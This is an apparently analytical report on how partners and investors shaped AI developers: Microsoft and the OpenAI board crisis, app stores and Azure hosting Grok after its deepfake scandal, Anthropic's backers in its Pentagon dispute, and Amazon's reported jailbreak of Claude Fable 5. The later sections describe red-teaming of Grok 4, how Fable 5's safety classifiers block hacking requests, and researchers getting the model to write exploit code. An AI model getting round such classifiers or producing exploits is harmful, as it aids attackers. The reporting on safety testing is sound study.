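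Microsoft's job offer still made the employees' threat much stronger. Toner said it "significantly increased the credibility of employees’ threats" and gave Altman more leverage. Without it, each employee would have had to weigh loyalty to Altman against losing a salary, valuable shares and access to large computers. The offer removed most of that risk, which may explain why almost everyone signed, including people who had no strong opinion of Altman.

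Without Microsoft, other employers would have competed for these researchers, and Altman could have raised money for a new company, as Nadella feared. A revolt would still have been dangerous for the board, but it would have been slower, and the staff would have scattered among several companies. That might have given the directors time to explain themselves or find a more widely acceptable chief executive. Microsoft sped up Altman's return, which the employees had probably made likely.

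Thrive's role is harder to separate from the employees' wishes. Some must have wanted Altman back because they admired him, others because their shares were worth far more if he returned, and many for both reasons. The directors also faced pressure from inside the company. Toner told an interviewer that a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to intimidate her, but she did not accuse an investor of this (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members*).

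### What the verdict decided

Musk claimed that Microsoft had helped to engineer a "coup" against the directors, but the jury never decided whether it had. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had brought his claims against OpenAI too late, so they did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claim against Microsoft too. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot", according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

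A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either. To win against Microsoft, Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI was breaching its duties and substantially helped it do so. According to the judge's January order, published by FindLaw, the evidence of Microsoft's knowledge that persuaded her to allow a trial dated from 2018 to 2022 and concerned OpenAI's donors and its turn towards profit. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, told The American Lawyer (2026) that his whole case was that Microsoft had been "a responsible partner" and knew of no conditions on Musk's donations. Microsoft could have won on that argument even if the jurors disapproved of what it did in November 2023.

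Musk said he would appeal. In late May his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case, on competition law (Swift, 2026, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). That phase could examine Microsoft's influence over OpenAI more closely, but it would address competition between companies, not whether a board should be able to dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts.

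## Microsoft and the app stores as hosts of xAI's Grok

Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much that investment influenced its conduct towards the company. Its dealings with Elon Musk's company xAI offer a comparison, because Microsoft sold xAI's Grok models to business customers but had no known stake in xAI. Apple and Google also hosted Grok by distributing its app to phone users through their app stores.

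### Who owned shares in xAI

On 6 January 2026, xAI (2026) announced that it had raised $20 billion, with Nvidia and the network-equipment maker Cisco as strategic investors. It did not name Microsoft, Apple or Google. The announcement covered only one funding round and did not list every participant, so any of the three could still hold a small stake, but there is no public evidence that one does.

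Google had an indirect interest in xAI through Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. It owned 6.11 percent of SpaceX at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026). On 2 February 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy xAI in a deal worth $250 billion, S&P Global (2026) reported. Google had no known stake in xAI during the January scandal over Grok's images, but it was about to become a part-owner of xAI's parent. By July its SpaceX shares were worth $94.1 billion, according to The Next Web's *Google reveals it holds $94.1bn in SpaceX shares after the IPO*. This investment gave Google a reason to avoid a quarrel with Musk, though nothing shows that Google acted for that reason.

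### Grok 3 arrives quickly and Grok 4 slowly

Microsoft added Grok 3 and a smaller version to Azure AI Foundry, its model catalogue, in May 2025. Jackson (2025) reported in *Microsoft Adds Musk's Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI's Disapproval* that Microsoft ran the models in its own data centres and billed customers itself. Warren (2025) reported in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had pushed to have them ready for the company's developer conference. Musk, who was suing Microsoft at the time, appeared in Nadella's keynote.

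Microsoft added Grok to Azure AI Foundry even though, only days earlier, the chatbot had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft deepens AI bet, adds xAI's Grok to Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4 two months later. In early July, Grok posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. Days afterwards, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a new model (Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Warren's sources said the messages had alarmed people at Microsoft, which was about to offer Grok 4 on Azure. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models as soon as they are released, but its staff spent July attacking Grok 4 to find its faults. One source called some of the early results "very ugly".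 By August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers.

Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft refused to give him a statement from a named spokesperson. But Microsoft's later actions fit his report. It made Grok 4 available to all Azure customers only in September, after a private preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*.

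The delay of about two months probably did Microsoft little harm. It had no known xAI shares to protect, whereas delaying an OpenAI model for as long would also have held back its own Copilot assistants.

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, soon after its chatbot had praised Hitler in public. Microsoft might have delayed an OpenAI model with the same history, so its delay of Grok 4 does not show that a host is stricter when it owns no shares in the developer.

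### What Microsoft published about Grok's safety

When Microsoft launched Grok 4, it said that it had worked closely with xAI for a month on "responsible design" and had run safety tests. It turned on its own content filter by default and told customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4* (2025), reported that the company's tests had found it "less aligned" than the other models Microsoft evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored worse on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Microsoft told customers to write their own safety instructions, use the filter and test the model before relying on it, because the filter might not catch every kind of harm.

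Sellers don't often publish that one of their products did worse in safety tests than the others they sell. Microsoft's warning let a bank or hospital choose a different model and gave xAI a commercial reason to improve, but it also passed some of the responsibility to customers. Microsoft did not say what xAI had changed during their month of joint work, after which Grok still fell short of the other models' standard.

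Microsoft announced on 27 February 2026, a few weeks after the scandal over Grok's images, that it was releasing Grok 4 for general use and adding a newer model, Grok 4.1 Fast (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). Microsoft's tests again suggested a higher risk of explicit or harmful content than with other Azure models. This time Microsoft added a safety prompt (standing instructions to the model) that customers could not switch off.

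Grok 4 on Azure produced text, not images, so the image scandal didn't directly involve what Microsoft was selling. But it showed a lot about how carefully xAI built its safeguards, which mattered to anyone reselling its models.

Microsoft's published warnings then failed to keep up with the models it offered. *Grok 4.2 Reasoning* (2026), Microsoft's page for the next model, gives the company's test results for Grok 4.1. The only results for Grok 4.2 come from xAI, which says the model is generally better than earlier versions at refusing harmful requests. Under several headings, including training time, Microsoft writes only that the provider has not supplied the information. Microsoft may well have tested Grok 4.2, but customers can't tell from the page whether it did.

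### What senators and regulators asked for in January 2026

In late 2025, X users found that Grok would undress people in photographs if they asked it to. EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, cites an estimate that Grok made 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, about 23,000 of them depicting children.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The $20 billion funding announcement came the day after Ofcom's first contact. Nvidia and the other investors had presumably agreed their terms earlier, and there is no public sign that any of them made the money conditional on fixing Grok.

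On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. They requested written answers by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office, argues that both companies' rules already banned the content at issue, and that doing nothing would undermine their claim in court that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly. The senators added that the companies had quickly removed apps used to report immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security.

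Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later, 28 campaign groups wrote to Google's chief executive asking him to remove both apps (UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026)). By then, California's attorney general had begun investigating xAI, and several countries had blocked Grok or opened inquiries, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

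### What Apple did in private, and the silence from Google

Neither company responded when The Record asked for comment on the senators' letter. But Apple's reply to the senators, which NBC News obtained in April, showed that Apple was pressing xAI in private at the time.

According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple said in a letter dated 30 January that it had found X and Grok in breach of its rules and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected xAI's first update because the "changes didn't go far enough". After a second round, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app, then approved a later version as substantially improved.

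Apple had a reason to sound strict, because it was defending itself to senators who had accused it of inaction. But it would have taken a serious risk by inventing rejected updates in a letter to Congress. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) quotes a statement X issued after NBC's report, which described xAI's safeguards and did not dispute Apple's account.

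Far less is known about Google. Its guidance for developers lists "AI-generated non-consensual deepfake sexual material" as a violation of its Android app rules. When iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* covered Apple's letter, neither Google nor the senators had shared any reply from the company. Google may have made the same threats as Apple, or none. When a report found other "nudify" apps in its store, Google did tell reporters that its enforcement was "ongoing", according to Android Authority.

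### Which changes came from regulators and which from Apple

xAI and X tightened Grok in steps. By 9 January, X had limited image generation in replies for users who did not pay, but paying subscribers could still use it, and so could anyone with the separate Grok app (MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026)). On 14 January, X said that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also blocked Grok and X users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

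The published accounts of the letter don't date Apple's demands, and in the same two weeks X was also dealing with Ofcom, California and foreign governments. MacRumors therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it calls Apple the instigator of the changes, as does The Next Web when it attributes them to the letter. The table shows how far each change can be traced to any one of these parties.

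| Change | Most likely source of the pressure |
|---|---|
| Limits for non-paying users on X, by 9 January | Unclear. Ofcom's deadline was the same day, and Apple may already have been in touch. |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing by Grok's account on X, 14 January | Unclear. Regulators and Apple both wanted something like it. |
| Blocks only where the images are illegal, 14 January | Governments. Apple's ban on offensive content does not depend on local law. |
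| Further revisions to the Grok app, by 30 January | Apple, which had rejected earlier versions |
| Consistent blocking of pornography on X for under-18s and unverified users, by October | Ofcom, which had found that some unverified users could still see it |

Apple's demands on the Grok app mattered partly because regulators had less power over it. Ofcom warned that British law limited what it could do about standalone chatbots, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Apple could apply its store rules to the app directly, without a new law, and it kept requiring changes to Grok after it was satisfied with X.

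Apple also acted much faster than the regulators, finishing its exchange with xAI by the end of January. Ofcom was still investigating in October, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the European Commission's investigation as unresolved in December. But Apple seems to have stopped too soon. NBC found in April that Grok could still make similar images, although far fewer were appearing on X. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform. Reuters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images when the user said the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). There is no public sign that Apple renewed its threat.

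Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A host that rejects an update still can't make the developer hire the staff needed to keep later updates safe.

### Pressure without shares

Apple and Microsoft had no vote, board seat or known shares in xAI, but both influenced how people could use Grok. Microsoft's delay, filter and fixed safety prompt applied to Grok on Azure and did nothing for people using it on X. Apple made xAI change the app itself. xAI could in principle have limited those changes to iPhones, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did.

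Apple's threat also worked better than removal might have. Removing the Grok app would have stopped new iPhone downloads, but people could still have used Grok through X, and Apple would have had nothing left to threaten. As long as the app stayed in the store, xAI had a reason to keep submitting fixes. But a developer may come to doubt a threat that the host never carries out, especially one made in secret.

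Hosts have other reasons not to act against Grok. Warren wrote that Microsoft wanted to host everyone's models, and a gap in its catalogue would send some customers to another cloud. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk had threatened in August 2025 to sue Apple for allegedly favouring OpenAI in its App Store rankings, and removing Grok would have given him another complaint. Google makes Gemini, which competes directly with Grok, so removing Grok would have looked self-serving even if Google had good reasons. None of the companies has said that these considerations influenced it.

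The case for removal was unusually strong because the content was probably illegal in part, both stores' rules banned it, and senators had publicly asked for removal. Yet neither store is known to have removed either app. This supports the prediction that partners try private messages and filters before suspending a model, although app stores are not strictly partners. It does not support the prediction that hosts with competing models press hardest, since Apple's pressure is documented and Google's is not. That comparison could change if Google's reply to the senators becomes public.

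In May 2026 a coalition of 55 US groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for offering "nudify" apps, citing Grok as the most prominent example. A successful case would give app stores a financial reason to remove such apps sooner.

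## Anthropic's backers in its dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on Claude, whereas senators and regulators in the Grok case wanted hosts to make the developer stricter. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier's products from military contracts.

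Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all put billions of dollars into Anthropic, and all three sell to the military. Each could defend the company, defend its two limits, do both, or stay out of the dispute.

### What each side wanted

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), it began working with the department in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025. It also built Claude Gov models to handle classified documents that ordinary Claude may refuse to work with. The department used Claude from March 2025 under terms that already contained both limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), which summarises a later Anthropic court filing. When the department began to insist on "all lawful uses" that September, Anthropic gave up every restriction except those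 two.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Lawfare reported that Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

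Anthropic said it set a limit on lethal autonomous warfare because Claude was not safe enough for it, and a limit on mass surveillance because the law was out of date. If the law was out of date, a promise to obey it would have allowed some of the surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent.

Albergotti's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (2026) reports that defense officials considered the exceptions unnecessary because both uses were already illegal. They also worried about control. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". He cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said the questions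 made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running, while Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. These details come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government's lawyer later told the judges that the main issue was trust and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

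A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might object during an operation. Anthropic answered that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company cannot see how the department uses it, alter it or shut it down. The department replied that Anthropic can change each new version before delivering it. Both claims are probably true. But if Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, it also could not check whether the department was respecting the limits.

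The designation went much further than changing suppliers. Anthropic accepted that the department had every right to cancel the contract and buy from someone else. On 27 February, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work.

### The designation and the lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from renting computers to Anthropic or reselling Claude to anyone. Anthropic said Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a broad ban. His formal decision, dated 3 March, was narrower and barred contractors only from using Claude in their work for the department.

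Hegseth used two procurement laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

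Anthropic has done worse in Washington, where a federal appeals court hears challenges under the other, broader law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation made under that law. MeriTalk reported that the two courts' decisions barred Anthropic from defence contracts but left it free to work for other agencies.

On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the department. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it performing tasks the department thought necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that its motive was irrelevant. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to counter sabotage and deception, not suppliers that openly enforce their own terms.

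Some points favour the dissent. Anthropic had argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms and then secretly broken them. Hegseth also let the department keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger. But the majority was right that a buyer can depend on its supplier's future versions even if the supplier cannot change the current one.

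Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The broader designation remains in force in the meantime.

### What the backers did in March

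The military contract mattered little to Anthropic's investors, since Mathews puts it at roughly 1 percent of annual revenue. The designation could have cost them much more. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* puts Anthropic's revenue in early March at an annual rate of about $19 billion, some 80 percent of it from business customers. If the designation had driven away a tenth of that business, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, compared with at most $100 million a year from the contract.

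Seven people interviewed by Reuters for its report of 4 March described investors who supported Anthropic but wanted it to settle. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, had been in touch with Anthropic's executives, and one source said they were discussing possible solutions with other investors. Some investors were also contacting people they knew in the Trump administration. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Claude that would cover every Pentagon contractor.

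Amazon seems to have been more cautious. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to two people who had been briefed on the meeting and spoke to Albergotti. This account is second-hand, and Amazon declined to comment. Amazon had a lot to lose on both sides. Anthropic was the biggest user of its Trainium chips, but Anthropic had also first worked with classified information through Amazon's cloud, so a quarrel with Hegseth could have hurt Amazon's government business. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, but no account includes what he advised.

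Other investors' public silence is hard to interpret. One told Albergotti that speaking up might anger the administration further. Another said that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing, in which case its silence was a favour to the company. That request explains Jassy's conduct less well, because he was in a meeting with the official who could withdraw the threat. He may have wanted to protect Amazon's sales to the military, or thought he would have more influence if he stayed neutral.

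| Date in 2026 | Backer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reported 4 March | Amazon | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side with Hegseth and discussed the dispute with Amodei |
| Reported 4 March | Lightspeed and Iconiq | Contacted Anthropic's executives and looked for solutions with other investors |
| 4 March | Amazon and Nvidia, through a trade group | Expressed concern about the designation in a letter |
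| Reported 5 March | Google, through trade groups | Urged Trump to reconsider the designation |
| Early March | Microsoft and Amazon | Said that Claude was still available in their products |
| 10 March | Microsoft | Filed a court brief in its own name |

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members also include Apple and OpenAI, sent the letter of 4 March. It did not name Anthropic, and it referred to the department's "consideration" of a designation that Hegseth had signed the day before. Groups representing Google and Apple, among others, sent the appeal to Trump. They warned that designating "any one American company" would have unintended consequences, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026). The passages that reporters quoted from both letters objected to the label but did not defend Anthropic's limits.

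The evidence that Claude stayed on sale comes from minor websites. The website longform.social reported the statements by Microsoft and Amazon, and The AI Report's *Major Tech Firms Back Anthropic in Lawsuit* added that Google was still selling Claude through its cloud. Keeping Claude on sale may have helped Anthropic more than the letters did. After Hegseth's post, a cautious cloud provider could have suspended all sales of Claude until the rules were clear, and Anthropic would have lost customers who had nothing to do with the military. The providers were also protecting their own resale fees.

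### Who signed the court briefs

Many supporters filed amicus briefs, in which people outside a lawsuit offer arguments to the judge. Some reports wrongly credited companies with briefs that employees or trade groups had signed.

Despite its title, Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI just filed a legal brief in support of Anthropic* reports that 37 people who worked at the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed the brief. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) puts the number at nearly 50, perhaps because more people had signed by then. They all signed in a personal capacity, so the brief does not show what Google or OpenAI thought.

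Reports that Google, Apple, Amazon and Nvidia backed the lawsuit rest partly on the actions of Chamber of Progress, a trade group. MyJoyOnline reported that these companies help fund the group and that it had joined a brief about free speech. In June the group signed another brief, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Amicus curiae brief in support of plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2026). A company that pays dues to a trade group has not necessarily approved every brief, though a large member that strongly objected could probably have made it hard for the group to sign.

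ITI, TechNet and two other trade associations filed a joint brief in San Francisco on 16 March (TechNet, 2026) and another in Washington on 22 April. That day, Anthropic gave the Washington court a list of everyone who had filed there in its support. The list did not include Amazon, Google, Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI or Microsoft as companies. Microsoft had filed only in San Francisco.

Anthropic's supporters defended different things in their briefs. Even Anthropic, in its lawsuit, did not ask the courts to impose its limits on the department. If Anthropic wins, the label will be removed, but the department can still buy another developer's model and use it for whatever that developer allows. A supporter with no view on autonomous weapons could therefore argue that the government had punished a company unlawfully.

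| Who signed | What they mainly defended |
|---|---|
| Google and OpenAI employees | Both limits, and Anthropic's right to set them |
| Chamber of Progress, with civil liberties groups | Anthropic's freedom of speech, including its choices about what Claude will express |
| ITI, TechNet and two other trade associations | Stable rules for government contracts, and companies' freedom of speech |
| ACT, a trade group that Apple reportedly funds | Small software suppliers that could not tell what the ban covered |
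| Microsoft | An orderly transition for contractors and time for a settlement, with brief support for similar limits |

The employees went furthest, writing that the best current AI systems could not safely handle fully autonomous lethal targeting and should not be available for mass surveillance of Americans. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had also signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse government requests for these uses, according to Fortune's *Google OpenAI employees back Anthropic legal fight military use of AI* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that worker groups also wanted executives at Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands.

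The trade associations were mainly concerned with their members' business. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) gave four main reasons for setting the designation aside, and none was that Anthropic's limits were right. The associations said that companies use Claude to write and test code throughout their products and often cannot tell afterwards which lines it wrote, so a contractor would struggle to prove that Claude had played no part in its work for the department. They also argued that the government may not force a developer to alter an "expressive product". If courts accept that argument, it will protect a developer's right to set limits, whatever those limits are.

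### What Microsoft asked for

Microsoft was the only big Anthropic partner to file a brief in its own name. On 10 March it asked the San Francisco court to temporarily suspend the designation for existing contracts (Microsoft, 2026). GeekWire's *Microsoft's brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance* presented the brief as a sign of closer ties with Anthropic and of Microsoft's willingness to challenge the government.

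Most of the nine-page brief is about disruption to contractors. The department had given itself six months to replace Claude, but the designation applied to its suppliers immediately. Microsoft had built Anthropic's technology into products it sold to the military, so it would have to find every use of Claude, rebuild the products and perhaps renegotiate contracts. It warned that the change could hamper American forces "at a critical point in time". It also expected companies to be more wary of government work if a contract dispute could end in a national-security label.

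Microsoft said its most important reason for seeking a pause was the chance of a negotiated settlement. It cited OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon as evidence that a deal was possible. If talks failed, it said, the Pentagon could use established legal procedures that would do less damage to the industry. Microsoft did not ask the court to decide whether Anthropic was entitled to its limits.

The brief mentions AI safeguards in two short passages. Microsoft agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance, but the companies differed on weapons. Microsoft opposed letting AI "start a war without human control", whereas Anthropic ruled out lethal autonomous warfare. A drone that chose and killed its own targets in a war people had already started would break Anthropic's limit but not Microsoft's. AP (2026) was therefore only partly right to report that Microsoft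 had sided with both of Anthropic's red lines.

Microsoft also wrote that its position was consistent with the law and that the government acknowledged this. The department had made much the same point to argue that the contract did not need to include the limits. Microsoft was therefore defending a principle the department said it already accepted, but not Anthropic's insistence on having the limits in writing.

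Microsoft opposed the Pentagon, a major customer, in court and publicly stated its views on surveillance and war, which it did not have to do to protect its contracts. In its brief, it described a close business relationship with Anthropic but did not mention that it had also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company.

### Whether calls for calm were calls for looser limits

Investors could want a settlement without wanting Anthropic to give up its limits. The department could have withdrawn the designation and stopped buying Claude. Investors would have avoided the ban they feared, and Anthropic would have kept both limits. When investors lobbied the administration for this kind of outcome, they were shielding Anthropic.

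The people who spoke to Reuters did not describe any investor asking Amodei to accept the department's terms. Some were annoyed that he had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". This criticises his manner, though investors who wanted him to give way might have said the same. Others thought he could not be seen to surrender, because that would alienate employees and the customers who had come to Anthropic for its stance. Claude had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that week. The limits had some commercial value, so even a purely self-interested investor had a reason to keep them.

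A settlement like OpenAI's could have required a real concession from Anthropic. OpenAI said its red lines were the same as Anthropic's, but Sam Altman said that the department already reflected these principles "in law and policy". If OpenAI's terms mainly restated existing law, copying them would have meant accepting the protection that Anthropic considered too weak on surveillance. If they went further, it is unclear why the department accepted from OpenAI what it refused Anthropic, though it may have mistrusted Anthropic. Microsoft recommended OpenAI's deal as a precedent without saying whether it thought the terms went beyond existing law.

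Some smaller investors objected to Anthropic's position. Mathews interviewed six, four of whom gave their names. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap said he "did not agree" with the company. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected its views but said people had to be realistic about rivals working under far fewer constraints. But Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital publicly supported Amodei, and Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Anthropic had done the right thing even if it lost money. Six people are too few to show what most of Anthropic's roughly 270 investors wanted.

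The evidence suggests that Anthropic's backers pressed for a quick settlement, with little sign of organised pressure to drop the limits. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed people with an interest in calming the dispute, and a large investor's private request to drop them might never have become public.

### What the backers changed

No backer is known to have changed Anthropic's position, and the big partners had no votes with which to overrule Amodei. Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms on 26 February and was still defending both limits in its October petition. It had dropped its other restrictions while negotiating with the department, but there is no evidence that investors asked it to. Amodei told investors on 3 March that he would keep looking for a solution. The next day a defense official reviewed Anthropic's latest draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Michael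 later declared the talks over.

The backers' effect on the government is harder to judge. Hegseth's formal decision was much narrower than his post of 27 February, so the cloud providers did not have to cut Anthropic off. But he signed it the day before the ITI letter and a week before Microsoft's brief. Private lobbying may have helped narrow the decision, or the department's lawyers may have told him that the law allowed nothing wider.

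Judge Lin blocked one of the designations on 26 March, which gave Microsoft part of the pause it wanted. According to later filings and news reports, her main reasons were retaliation against Anthropic's speech and the department's rushed procedure. She might well have ruled the same way without Microsoft's support.

Microsoft's conduct supports the prediction that partners defend a developer against demands for looser limits to the extent that their own sales are at stake. The evidence is weaker that companies most in need of the government's goodwill say the least. Amazon was quiet, and the only known support from Nvidia, which needs export permission, came through trade groups. But Microsoft said the most, even though it depends heavily on government contracts.

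The September ruling gives partners a new reason to dislike such limits. A cloud provider that builds a developer's model into military products now risks having to remove it if the developer refuses a use the department wants. Next time, a partner may ask the developer to loosen its terms before the department does.

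## Amazon's warning to the US government about Claude Fable 5

Amazon declined to side with Anthropic when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in early 2026. In June, Amazon gave the government a reason to act against Anthropic when it told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. About a day later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which limit which foreign persons may receive a technology, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

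### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards.

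The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Someone could therefore get past Fable 5's safeguards and still get little that would help an attacker. The dispute over Amazon's findings is largely about whether its researchers got beyond the safety margin.

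Anthropic doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers from Anthropic, the US and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking them. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that people would probably find narrower ones.

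Amazon knew this family of models well. It was one of 12 launch partners in Glasswing, which began in April with an earlier version of Mythos. It was also selling Fable 5 to its own customers through its Bedrock catalogue and through a Claude service that Anthropic runs on Amazon's cloud, as AWS (2026) announced.

Amazon's researchers began their reported tests after Fable 5's public release. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the weakness. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It acknowledged the exploit code on 30 June. Anthropic's first statement made the finding sound milder than it was, though the company may not have thought the code mattered, because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

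### From a phone call to a shutdown

Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan how the warning reached the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He reportedly stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

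Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Axios does not name them or describe their evidence, so it is unclear whether they had found problems themselves or were repeating Amazon's warning. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then called a meeting of top White House officials.

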